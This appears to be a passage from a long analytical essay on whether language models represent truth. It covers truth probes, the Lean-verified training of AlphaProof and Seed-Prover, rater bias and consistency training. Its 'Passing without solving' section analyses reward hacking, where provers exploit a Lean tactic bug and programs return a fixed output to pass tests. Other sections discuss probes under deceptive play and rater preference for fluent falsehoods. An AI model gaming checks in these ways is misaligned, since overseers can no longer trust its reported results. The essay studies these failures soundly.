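The signal partly transfers between subjects. The probe trained on cities is nearly perfect on cities and much worse on other subjects. Training on word meanings, which cover many topics, gives better transfer. These results use the best layer for each model and pair of subjects, so they are somewhat inflated.

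The comparison is a little unfair to two-way probes, because they were never trained on invented names and the 90% guarantee doesn't cover statements from a new source. A three-way probe trained only on the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on those statements, so much of the gain probably comes from training on the third class. Still, the failure matters to anyone who uses a two-way probe as a lie detector, because a confident score doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the claim.

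The third signal also calls for caution, because invented names look unfamiliar and a probe could be detecting odd spelling rather than missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that more natural examples of missing knowledge are needed. On a related problem, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a probe's boundary moves when the definition of truth changes.

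Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the "true" and "false" directions are not opposites, and conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. This may partly result from how they trained the probes. If true statements sit at the point (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" ones at (0, 1), then true and false are exact opposites. But the direction that separates true from the other two with the widest gap is (1, −1), and the one for false is (−1, −1), at right angles to it. The "neither" statements tilt both of these directions, so the angle between them doesn't show that the model lacks a single axis from false to true.

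### When an internal state counts as a belief

A probe that predicts truth well has found something that correlates with truth in the test data. Herrmann and Levinstein ask what more is needed to call this a belief, and propose four requirements, each of which a model can meet to some degree.

**Accuracy.** The state should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have learned the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Most of the probes described above meet this requirement for simple facts. In *DePass* (2025), probes on Llama and Qwen models often exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle and later layers on two standard sets of true and false statements. The weakness of this requirement is that it can be tested only on settled claims, where truth usually coincides with what is easy to verify online or accepted by scientists.

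**Coherence.** A probe's verdicts should be logically consistent and stay the same when a claim is reworded. A probe that classifies "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also classify "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. The probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues failed this test on sentences with "not". In later work by Poulis and colleagues, a probe trained on single facts also worked on negated facts in the middle layers, and at layer 25 it worked on pairs joined by "and" as well. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested negation but left combinations of claims to future work. Coherence tests don't need truth labels, so they can include claims whose truth nobody knows, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

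**Uniformity** means that the same way of reading the state should work for every subject, since otherwise we could not use it where we don't already know the answers. The evidence is mixed. At layer 25, a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained only on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, and 1.0 when the prompt asked for an assessment. A surface feature shared by "37 + 15 = 52" and "Paris is in France" seems unlikely to explain that. The losses in the Trilemma table and the failures on counting are evidence against uniformity. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also reports that the directions for correct answers in different tasks are nearly perpendicular, and connects this with the failure of probes to transfer.

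If an internal state represents truth, the model should use it when it produces text. Researchers test this by changing the state and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark altered activations along a truth direction they had found and checked whether the model's answers to true-or-false questions changed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activations just before the word that makes a claim true or false, and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The extra effect on the correct ending was moderate, at 0.44 standard deviations for sAwMIL, 0.41 for the two-direction probe of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.16 for the mean-difference probe. A better test is hard to design because nobody knows how a model should use a belief in general. Herrmann and Levinstein note that even a deceptive model would do better with more true beliefs.

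For short factual claims, some models come reasonably close to meeting all four requirements in certain layers. For claims that take several steps to check, they don't, or at least no linear probe has shown that they do. Herrmann and Levinstein think it possible that no state in a language model will meet the requirements. But they reject the argument that a model can't have beliefs because its training only rewards prediction. That argument makes the same mistake as line 4 of the differentiability argument.

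### Truth, common opinion and confidence

A probe that works on cities and capitals could be detecting at least three things: whether a claim is true, whether most texts agree with it, or whether the model is confident of it. All three hold for "Paris is in France." The table shows what a probe's score should be for claims where the three differ.

| Claim | Probe reads truth | Probe reads common opinion | Probe reads the model's confidence |
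|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that most texts state and the model has learned | high | high | high |
| A misconception that most texts repeat and the model has learned to reject | low | high | low |
| A misconception that most texts repeat and the model accepts | low | high | high |
| A fact that texts state correctly but the model has not learned | high | high | middling |

Common misconceptions are therefore the natural test. *DePass* uses two collections, and one of them, TruthfulQA, consists largely of questions that people often get wrong. A probe that scores well on it isn't just following the most popular answer. But many misconceptions are famous for being wrong, and the model may have read plenty of texts that correct them, so a good score can't show that it has access to truth beyond the texts. If every text has the same mistake, as with the letters about the sunken ship, no probe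 could find it.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines false claims that many people believed in some past era. A probe that separated these from claims that were false even by the standards of the time was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. This suggests that the model's signal for "people once believed this" is separate from its signal for truth. As with the change of prompt, the angle alone is weak evidence, and the paper acknowledges that its truth probe may still be tracking coherence or likelihood.

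Marks and Tegmark's data include a set called "likely", which labels whether a token is a probable continuation of a text that makes no factual claim. A probe trained on this set learns about plausibility and nothing about truth. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) applied such probes to true and false statements and found that they transferred better when built from a description of how one part of a layer transforms its input than when built from the activations. The paper interprets the better transfer as success in capturing how a model comes to output a truthful statement. The result could equally mean that plausible and true statements are hard to tell apart in these datasets.

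Confidence is harder to separate from truth, because a model that has learned the truth ought to be confident of it. The evidence suggests that a model carries more than one relevant signal. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a study by Kumaran in which models answered a question, reported their confidence, and later chose whether to stand by the answer. The reported confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while adjusted token probabilities did track correctness. Miao and Ungar found that the direction behind a model's stated confidence was almost perpendicular to that of a probe for accuracy. *Not One Belief* also found that, in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's output moved with whichever answer the model kept. Such a probe would seem to detect truth on questions that the model gets right, but would be wrong whenever the model kept a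 wrong answer.

Another problem is that a probe meant to detect truth may instead detect the model's own output. If a model answers truthfully in every training example, its answer always matches the correct one, so those examples can't show which of the two a probe has learned to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied this in a game in which models sometimes had to deceive. Probes trained on honest play tracked the correct answer in the middle layers, but in later layers their predictions flipped when the model lied. Someone who looked only at the later layers might conclude that the model no longer represented the truth, when the probe had been tracking what the model was about to say. The paper recommends training probes on both honest and deceptive examples, and applying one fixed probe to both before concluding that anything inside the model has changed.

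Orgad and colleagues found some evidence that a model may encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. They also found that signals about truthfulness are concentrated in the exact words of the answer, and that these signals transfer poorly between datasets. *Communications of the ACM* reports that this will make it hard to build a lie detector that works in all situations.

### What the graded scores mean for the argument

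According to the differentiability argument, a trained network represents accuracy but not truth. A defender might point out that a probe's score is a number between 0 and 1, so probes have found only another graded quantity.

Suppose a probe gives "Rome is in Italy" a score of 0.92 and "Rome is in Spain" a score of 0.08. The scores are equally accurate, because each is 0.08 away from the truth value, for a Brier penalty of 0.0064. If the network's state recorded only how accurate its credences were, it would be the same for both statements, and no probe could separate them. Probes do separate them, so the state differs according to which statement is true, as we would expect from a credence about truth.

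Some probes, such as those of Orgad and colleagues, look for something closer to accuracy, namely whether the model's own answer is right. But the claim that an answer is right is itself true or false, so a network that kept track of whether its answers were right would be representing a truth about itself.

A probe's scores are also graded partly because of the probe itself. Poulis and colleagues end theirs with a logistic curve, which gives values strictly between 0 and 1 whatever the network contains. If a network stored truth as an exact 0 or 1 among thousands of other numbers, a probe that also picked up some of those numbers would still return scores like 0.92. A probe with a hard cut-off would make a graded state look two-valued.

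We also can't take a probe's score as the model's credence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe can't tell true claims from false ones. Passing a score through a logistic curve puts it between 0 and 1 but doesn't make it a probability. We would have to check that the scores are well calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims scored at 0.7 are true. Even then, the model might not have a credence of 0.7 in those claims.

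## Systems trained on the verdict of a checker

Many systems now learn from the verdicts of a checker, which returns only yes or no, unlike a probe, whose scores need calibrating. The network writes an answer, a program or a person marks it, and training makes accepted answers more likely, as in policy gradient methods. The training signal has two values, as truth does, but a "yes" means only that the answer passed the check.

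### One round of training in a theorem prover

Proof assistants are among the strictest checkers. Lean, the proof assistant that most current systems use, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. People usually build a Lean proof from tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks the complete proof.

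Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write such proofs. Its 3-billion-parameter network takes as input the current state of a proof, meaning the assumptions and the remaining goals. It returns probabilities for possible next tactics and an estimate of how many steps are left.

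The network began as an ordinary language model, with next-word prediction on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then trained on about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written proofs. To provide practice problems, a version of the Gemini language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with several attempts at each problem. One round of the main training goes like this:

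1. A program picks a statement and decides at random whether the network should prove or disprove it. Suppose the task is to prove "if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold".
2. The network suggests tactics, and Lean runs them and discards any that cause an error. A search program explores the most promising branches. Here, one tactic assumes "P and Q", which leaves the goal "Q and P". Another tactic simplifies this goal with the help of the assumption, and nothing remains to prove.
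3. Lean checks the result. An attempt ends with a proof, a disproof or an exhausted computing budget.
4. The program saves a successful attempt as pairs of states and tactics, in this case two pairs. It throws failed attempts away.
5. The network trains on batches in which 90% of the pairs come from its own successes and 10% from Mathlib. The loss for the tactics is cross-entropy. The targets for the number of remaining steps are 2 for the first state and 1 for the second.

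The update makes the saved tactics more likely. Lean's verdict determines which pairs the network trains on but does not appear in either loss, so backpropagation never has to pass through it.

Checking tactics one at a time eases the sampling problem. Suppose a proof needs ten tactics and the network picks the right one with probability ¼ each time. If it wrote the whole proof at once, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. If Lean could confirm each correct choice, about 40 tries would be enough. Lean confirms only that a tactic is legal, and a legal tactic may not lead to a proof, but the network's estimate of the remaining steps helps the search abandon bad branches.

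In a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translation system translated 60% correctly with one attempt at each. Mistranslations do little harm at this stage, because each is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and the network learns from disproofs as well as proofs.

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) uses the verdict more directly, giving a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and −1 otherwise, so failures also affect the weights. Before training, the developers removed problems that the model proved more than three times in a short trial, along with those it could never prove. AlphaProof's program similarly favours problems with a mixed record. A possible reason is that the policy gradient is about 25 times larger at a success rate of 50% than at 99%. Over more than 1,000 training steps, Seed-Prover's success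 rate on its practice problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of calls to Lean and other tools fell from about 15 to 10.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Human experts translated the 2024 IMO problems into Lean, and AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Each proof took two to three days, far longer than the contestants had. Together with a separate geometry system, AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

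Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. It solved 39.4% of them with a long search, and 56.1% with further training for each problem. In that training, a language model wrote many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof practised on them. Easier variants give the network successes to learn from when it can't yet solve the original.

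Later systems improved quickly. *Seed-Prover 1.5* solved 88% of PutnamBench, which then contained 660 past Putnam problems, and 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 competition. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that by September 2026 the developers of several systems had reported solving all 672 problems then in PutnamBench.

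Training on Lean's verdicts doesn't explain all of this progress, because some of the later systems work by directing general-purpose language models. Asher and colleagues gave 52 lemmas to seven such models, and each proved at least 45. Still, AlphaProof and Seed-Prover are gradient-trained networks that learned from an all-or-nothing verdict, and they improved greatly at a task with an exact standard of correctness.

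### What a checked proof guarantees

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. This holds whether the network found the proof by insight or luck, and however confident it was. The axioms still need checking, because a proof is trivial if the file declares the desired claim as an axiom. AlphaProof's developers therefore run each finished proof through a separate copy of Lean and confirm that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

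If the kernel rejects a proof, the statement may still be true. When AlphaProof finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the statement remains undecided.

The kernel also cannot compare the formal statement with the question that somebody had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. Here are three versions of it:

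| Formal statement | Status |
|---|---|
| If K is compact and not empty and f is continuous on K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | The intended theorem |
| The same, without "not empty" | False, because an empty K contains no x |
| For every y in K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) | Trivially true, since x can be y itself |

A prover given the false version will fail or find a disproof, which gives people a reason to look again. The trivial version is more dangerous because the prover will succeed at once, and its result will look like a proof of the theorem.

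*Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists other Lean files that compile without stating the intended result. One defined "congruent number", a term from number theory, as "True". Another stated only one direction of an equivalence. The paper concludes that people will always have to audit the statements, since no automatic test can establish that a definition means what it should.

Lean's arithmetic conventions can also change a statement's meaning. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0 and 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. The claim that a − b + b always equals a is therefore false for natural numbers.

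Such errors are common. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five collections used to test provers. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also proved a defect, for example by finding a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. These figures aren't an error rate, because the versions overlap and some warnings are harmless. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests translation on 227 statements from university textbooks. Asher and colleagues report that for one system in that study, the share of translations that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share the study's judges accepted as faithful.

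Research mathematics has the same problem. Asher and colleagues worked on a Lean proof of the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which concerns sets of points that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. One proposition in the project assumed that the smallest convex shape around a family of thin tubes was exactly a plank, which can never happen. "If A, then B" is automatically true when A is impossible, so an AI agent could prove the proposition without any geometry. The agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, found the mistake, which earlier reviews had missed. The team then repaired the statement and confirmed that its new assumptions can hold. People had already found three similar errors.

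*The Faithfulness Gap* warns that misstated theorems in a library could support later proofs that should not exist. This seems overstated for Lean, because whenever a proof uses a lemma, the kernel checks that the lemma's assumptions have been proved. An impossible assumption therefore makes the lemma useless but cannot make the main theorem false. The harm comes when people cite the lemma for what its name suggests. This check does not catch misstatements in the main theorem or its definitions, and Asher and colleagues recommend that human reviewers concentrate on them. Their Kakeya project has about 650,000 lines, which would take an engineer about two months to read at 10,000 lines a day.

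### Passing without solving

Lean is a good proof checker, but versions before 4.20.0 had a bug in "apply?", a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. The tactic could report success when no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check, without the usual warning about an unfinished proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug, one in a collection of school competition problems and two in PutnamBench.

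They conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, and they don't show that the model learned to use the bug through training. But a simple calculation shows how it could have.

Suppose 50% of a network's answers are right, 49.9% contain ordinary mistakes and 0.1% use a loophole. The checker accepts 95% of the right answers, 1% of the ordinary mistakes and every answer that uses the loophole. About 97% of its verdicts are correct. But the network would get the most reward by using the loophole every time, because that earns 1 per answer, while right answers earn only 0.95 on average.

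Gradient ascent would approach this optimum slowly. As with the logic gates under softmax, the slope for each kind of answer is its share times the gap between its acceptance rate and the average acceptance rate. The average is 0.48 at the start, which gives a slope of 0.23 for right answers and 0.0005 for the loophole, so training first makes right answers more common. Once nearly all answers are right, the average is about 0.95 and the loophole still has an advantage of 0.05, so further training would gradually make the network worse. How soon this matters depends mostly on how often the network tries the loophole.

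Tests of computer code leave more room for such loopholes than Lean does, because a test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs. Suppose the task is to remove the duplicates from a list, and the only test expects the list 3, 1, 3, 2 to become 3, 1, 2. A program that ignores its input and always returns 3, 1, 2 passes. A program that returns 1, 2, 3 fails, even though it has removed the duplicates and the task did not mention order.

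Rejecting right answers is usually less harmful in training than accepting wrong ones. If the test rejects programs that sort their output, the network can learn to keep the original order, which is also correct. If the test accepts a fixed output, the network may learn to produce that output instead of solving the task. Both mistakes matter when measuring ability. If a true theorem is formalized as a false statement, every honest attempt to prove it fails, as with a test that rejects all correct programs. If the formal statement is trivial, a prover can get credit without proving the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that correcting such defects can raise or lower a prover's reported score.

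More tests would catch the program with the fixed output, but they can't provide the guarantee that a proof does, because a program could still fail on an input that nobody tried. Developers could ask for a Lean proof that the program meets its specification, but the specification would have to match what they meant, as with the theorem about maximum values.

### Human ratings and factuality training

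Most questions people ask a chatbot come with neither a formal statement nor a test suite, so developers have relied on human judgement. *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) examines InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in 2022. For its preference training, forty English-speaking workers compared sample answers to each prompt. OpenAI asked them to value truthful, helpful and harmless answers. The workers often disagreed.

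Disagreement among raters matters more because some of their errors lean the same way and so don't cancel out. Mitchell (2024), in *From Pre-trained Language Models to Useful AI Systems*, writes that annotators often prefer an eloquent answer to a more factual one, which leads to models "optimized for rhetoric rather than truth". The programming site Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers a week after the model's release because they were often wrong but typically looked good.

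A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on what a network learns to say. Suppose raters approve a plain, true answer 45% of the time and an eloquent, false one 55% of the time. If the network gives the true answer with probability p, its expected approval is 0.45p + 0.55(1 − p). If p is the logistic function of an adjustable score θ, the slope of expected approval with respect to θ is −0.1 × p(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. Training that only maximised approval would therefore drive the probability of the true answer towards zero, even though raters approve it 45% of the time. Engineers usually limit this effect by penalising large departures from the original model.

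The factor in front of p(1 − p) is the judge's acceptance rate for the true answer minus its rate for the false one, which is 1 for a perfect judge.

Mitchell proposed two ways of training or correcting models for factuality without more human ratings. The method for short answers uses a second model to detect which answers support or contradict one another, then selects a consistent set. The method for longer texts samples several answers, estimates how truthful each one is from reference material or the model's own confidence, and trains the model to prefer the answers rated more truthful.

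Comparing answers with reference material bases the preference on a source that people can check, although the source's errors and gaps carry over. Confidence and consistency are weaker evidence, because a misconception that every text repeats can score well on both. Training on these signals could reduce random errors, but it would reinforce such misconceptions.

Since then, language models have taken over some of the rating. Seed-Prover, for example, uses a separate network to split a theorem into lemmas, and training rewards a proposed split only if Lean accepts its structure, it contains at least three lemmas, and a language model scores it highly enough. A mistaken score wastes time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted, because Lean still checks the proof of every lemma.

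A language model's mistakes matter more when it makes the final judgment. In the *Beyond Compilation* study, a translation passed if it compiled and two language models both judged it faithful. This test agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of audited cases. Asher and colleagues also describe Atlas, Meta's large library of machine-written Lean. Within hours of its release, experts found theorems that assumed what they were supposed to prove. In one case, the system's language-model judge had given a circular argument 5 out of 5.

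### How closely the verdict depends on the fact

A kernel check, a test result and a rater's choice between two answers can each be written as 0 or 1, and none of them has a gradient. So discreteness can't explain why one of these training signals is a better guide to truth than another. The table compares what each verdict depends on.

| Checker | What a "yes" depends on | How a wrong answer can pass | How a right answer can fail |
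|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, with a statement that experts have checked | Whether the proof establishes the statement | A bug or an extra axiom | The proof skips a step |
| Lean, with an automatic translation | Whether the proof establishes the translation | The translation is trivial | The translation is false |
| Tests of a program | The program's output on the tested inputs | The program returns a fixed output | The test demands an unstated detail |
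| Language-model judge | How the judge model scores the answer | A circular argument reads well | The answer takes an unfamiliar form |
| Human rating | What the rater knows and likes | The answer is fluent | The answer is plain |

We can apply Nozick's test for beliefs to verdicts by asking whether the verdict would have changed if the fact had been different. If somebody changes a provable Lean statement into a false one, no proof of it will pass unless Lean has a bug. If somebody breaks a program only on inputs that no test covers, the program still passes. If an eloquent answer gives the wrong year for a battle, a rater who doesn't know the date will probably still approve it.

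The same checker can therefore be reliable for one question and useless for another. A historian's rating of the answer about the battle would depend closely on what actually happened, and a test suite that covers every possible input of a small program is as good as a proof that the program is correct.

Munn and colleagues object that a model trained to predict text may often state truths but has no procedure for verifying them. A system that keeps its checker after training has one, though it lies outside the network. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, some problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers for each of these, most of them wrong. In searches of up to ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong ones for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6. The remaining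 wrong candidates could waste computing time, but none could have led to a proof that the checker, Lean, would accept.

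## What another way of training would have to supply

Lean can reject a wrong Olympiad answer because the problem is mathematical and somebody has stated it exactly. Most questions have no such checker. For a system's answers to follow the truth on those questions too, its training has to meet four requirements, whether or not it uses gradients.

### Four requirements

The training signal has to depend on the fact itself, not only on what people say about it. If the crew of the ship that sank in 1850 would have written the same letters after a storm as after a fraud, no method of training on the letters can reveal the cause. A diver's report on the wreck might reveal it, because holes drilled from the inside are far more likely after a fraud than after a storm. Text can also meet this requirement, as it does for the capital of Australia.

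The system's answers must also change when the fact changes, which is the truth-tracking test for beliefs. Accurate training labels don't guarantee this. A network trained on accurate thermometer readings to predict frost from the date alone may be right on 95% of nights, but it will still predict frost on an unusually warm night in January. A network can also lose track after training, because its weights stay fixed. A model that learned a prime minister's name will keep giving it after someone else takes office unless it is retrained or given new evidence in its input.

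The system's commitments have to obey logic, so that it never asserts both P and not-P. One of the two must be false, and if the system reasons from both, it can derive any conclusion at all. For example, "a storm sank the ship" implies "a storm sank the ship or the moon is made of cheese". Together with "no storm sank the ship", that implies the moon is made of cheese.

Finally, asserting a claim, denying it and withholding judgement have to be different responses. Someone who has only the crew's letters should neither assert nor deny that there was a storm, and a system with no third option has to guess. A system that treats every unsupported claim as false will contradict itself, because it will deny both that a storm sank the ship and that no storm did.

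### What a differentiable objective rules out

A differentiable objective doesn't rule out any of these. The source of the labels or verdicts determines whether the signal depends on the fact, and the policy gradient works with any verdict, including the result of an experiment. The examples largely determine whether the answers change with the fact. If the frost data include the evening temperature and enough warm nights in January, a network that uses only the date will have a higher loss than one that uses the temperature.

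To learn to withhold judgement, a network needs only a third output and a suitable scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Suppose 70% of the claims in some group are true. Asserting one of them then has an expected score of 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, and denying it 0.3 − 6.3 = −6. If the network starts with a probability of ⅓ for each response, its average score is −2.67. The same softmax calculation as for the logic gates gives slopes of 0.22 for asserting, −1.11 for denying and 0.89 for withholding, so gradient ascent will end with the network withholding. If 95% of the claims were true, asserting would have an expected score of 0.5 and the network would learn to assert.

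Consistency is the hard requirement, because the system must never assert both P and not-P. A loss adds up penalties on training examples, so it can make contradictions rare but doesn't exclude them on new questions. A zero-one loss or an evolutionary search has the same weakness. A guarantee has to come from the structure of the system. For example, the network can compute a single credence p for P, and a program can use 1 − p for not-P and assert only claims with credence above 0.9, so it can't assert both. But "Toronto is the capital of Canada" contradicts "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" without containing the word "not", so the program also needs the rule that Canada has only one capital. With many linked claims, it has to check the whole set, and n claims have 2ⁿ possible combinations of truth values.

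### Generating freely and filtering

In a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Joscha Bach*), Joscha Bach suggested leaving the language model much as it is and adding a filter. One would raise the model's temperature until its output is perhaps "90% nonsense and 10% viable", and a prover would pick out the viable part. The program divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. In the earlier example with four words, the probabilities were 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, so unlikely words turn up more often.

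Bach compared this to human creativity, in which people imagine many solutions and discard most of them. He doubted that reinforcing a model until it gave only one possible answer was the way to make it coherent. AlphaProof works roughly as he described, except that it also trains the generator on the proofs that Lean accepts.

The filter has to be very good, because most of the outputs it checks are wrong. If 10% of the outputs are right and the filter never errs, the program needs about ten attempts for each right answer and prints only right answers. If the filter also accepts 5% of the wrong outputs, it lets through 45 wrong answers for every 100 right ones, so 31% of what the program prints is wrong.

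What the filter tests also matters. Bach spoke of building a core that is "internally coherent" and of testing ideas for consistency with axioms. This would catch logical contradictions, but the storm and the fraud are both consistent stories, and a prover can establish that there was a storm only if somebody gives it premises that imply one. Elsewhere in the interview, Bach said that he treats an idea as something that may or may not be true, and might then try to prove it or run an experiment. The experiment would supply the missing fact. He counted the lack of a real-time connection to the world among the clear limitations of language models, though he expected this to be solvable without fundamentally new algorithms. His scheme does handle withholding an answer well, since the program can print nothing when no candidate passes.

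### Making a model's answers agree

Without a prover, a language model can check its own statements against each other. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) starts from the observation that models can judge fairly reliably how statements are related, even when they get the facts wrong. A model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may still answer correctly after reading that he lived from 1889 to 1977.

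Suppose a model has written "Toronto is the capital of Canada". The program prompts the model for statements that this implies and statements that contradict it, and gets "The Canadian parliament meets in Toronto" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". The model then gives the three statements probabilities of being true, say 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. The program looks for the most probable set of truth values that respects the logical relations. If the Toronto claim is true, the claim about parliament must be true and the one about Ottawa false, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the Toronto claim is false, the other two can each be true or false, and the most probable combination has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. So the program marks the Toronto claim as false, although the model gave it 0.6, and trains the model on the sentence about Ottawa in the usual way. As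 with Lean's verdicts, backpropagation does not have to pass through this all-or-nothing choice.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with no human labels beyond a few examples in the prompts. The first column of figures is for CREAK, a set of claims. The other two are for 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland".

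| Method | Claims judged correctly | Pairs with both claims judged true | Pairs with both claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 71.7% | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Training on the model's own likeliest claims | 80.0% | 20.4% | 47.6% |
| Deductive Closure Training | 83.5% | 19.2% | 49.6% |

Without the consistency step, accuracy on the claims was 77.5%, so that step seems to account for about half of the gain, though the figures vary by about three points between runs. Contradictions became much rarer, but the trained model still accepted both claims in nearly a fifth of the pairs.

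The method also helps a model draw simple consequences. After ordinary fine-tuning on sentences like "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", a model correctly answered only 2.2% of questions like "Who is the child of Karen Lawrence?" Deductive Closure Training raised this to 48.3%, but reached only 10.7% and 15.7% on two other sets of reversed statements.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method, which trains a model on its own output, improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The related answers that the model generates must be right with probability at least p*, and seeing a right one must multiply the model's chance of answering correctly by at least 1/p*. If p* is 0.8, for example, a chance of 0.6 has to rise to at least 0.75. The method therefore spreads knowledge that the model mostly has already, and like other training on consistency,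 it may also reinforce common misconceptions.

Engineers can instead take the starting statements from a trusted source and fix their truth value at 1, which adds facts from outside the model. But the procedure works just as well when the statements are false. In one test, researchers used deliberately false statements and asked the model questions that depended on their consequences. With ten such statements, the model gave the answers that followed from them on 0.7% of the questions after ordinary fine-tuning, and on 41.7% after the best version of Deductive Closure Training. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use the method to make a model produce consistent misinformation.

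The basic version also gives every statement a 1 or a 0, so it cannot leave any undecided. They suggest a variant that would compute probabilities instead. The search takes little computation only because they use a single layer of consequences. Once the program fixes the starting claim as true or false, it can settle every other claim separately. In a web of claims that constrain one another, it might have to try a huge number of combinations.

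### Turning rules into a loss

Engineers sometimes know a logical rule in advance and want the network to follow it. Like logic gates, the rule needs a continuous version before gradient descent can use it. The online essay *The Neuro-Symbolic Conundrum* describes this detour as rather absurd, since computers turn continuous voltages into bits, use the bits to approximate continuous numbers, and then have to get back to symbols.

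A differentiable logic layer computes how badly the network's outputs break a rule and adds the result to the loss. People supply the rule, whereas the logic-gate networks of Petersen and colleagues learn which gates to use. Suppose the rule is "every dog is a mammal" and the network gives a picture 0.9 for "dog" and 0.3 for "mammal". If the two outputs are independent probabilities, the chance of a dog that isn't a mammal is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and a natural loss is −log(1 − 0.63), or 0.99. Its slope is −2.43 for "mammal" and 1.89 for "dog", so gradient descent raises the "mammal" output and lowers the "dog" output. The rule can show that the outputs conflict but not which one is wrong, so labels are still needed to determine that.

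How a logical rule is translated into a training objective matters a good deal. Suppose a network has separate outputs a for P and b for not-P, and the rule is that exactly one of them is true. If the outputs are treated as independent, the probability of this is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, which are coherent credences, it is only 0.52. Its slope is 0.2 in a and −0.2 in b, so training to satisfy the rule pushes a towards 1 and b towards 0 without any evidence about P. The objective therefore rewards certainty, which is bad for a system that should sometimes withhold judgement. The penalty (a + b − 1)² avoids this because it is 0 whenever a and b sum to 1, as 0.6 and 0.4 do, and positive otherwise, for example 0.04 when both are 0.6.

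Such penalties are useful for teaching a network rules that people already know, but the network can still break them on new inputs. They can also require a lot of computation. Finding the exact probability that a set of rules holds may mean adding up every combination of truth values, and 30 linked claims have about a billion combinations.

### Replacing the loss with constraints

The method in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (February 2026) trains without a loss. Every unit outputs exactly 1 (true) or −1 (false), according to the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. On every training example, this sum must differ from zero by at least a set amount, the margin. The total size of each unit's weights is fixed, so a unit that spreads its weights over many inputs can't keep a large margin. With the setting used in most of the experiments, each unit ends up depending on at most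 three inputs, provided that it sees enough combinations of them during training. Such a unit copies one input or takes the majority of three, possibly after negating some of them. The majority of −1, x and y is true only if x and y are both true, which makes the unit an AND. Replacing −1 with 1 makes it an OR.

For every training example, the program keeps a separate copy of each value and weight at each place where the network uses it. It then looks for numbers that meet two conditions: every unit obeys its rule, and all copies of the same quantity agree. Either condition is easy to impose alone. If z is the list of all the copies, A(z) is the nearest list that meets the condition on units and B(z) is the nearest list whose copies agree, then each step replaces z with

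z + β(B(2A(z) − z) − A(z)),

where β is the step size. The program has found a solution when the expression in the outer brackets is zero.

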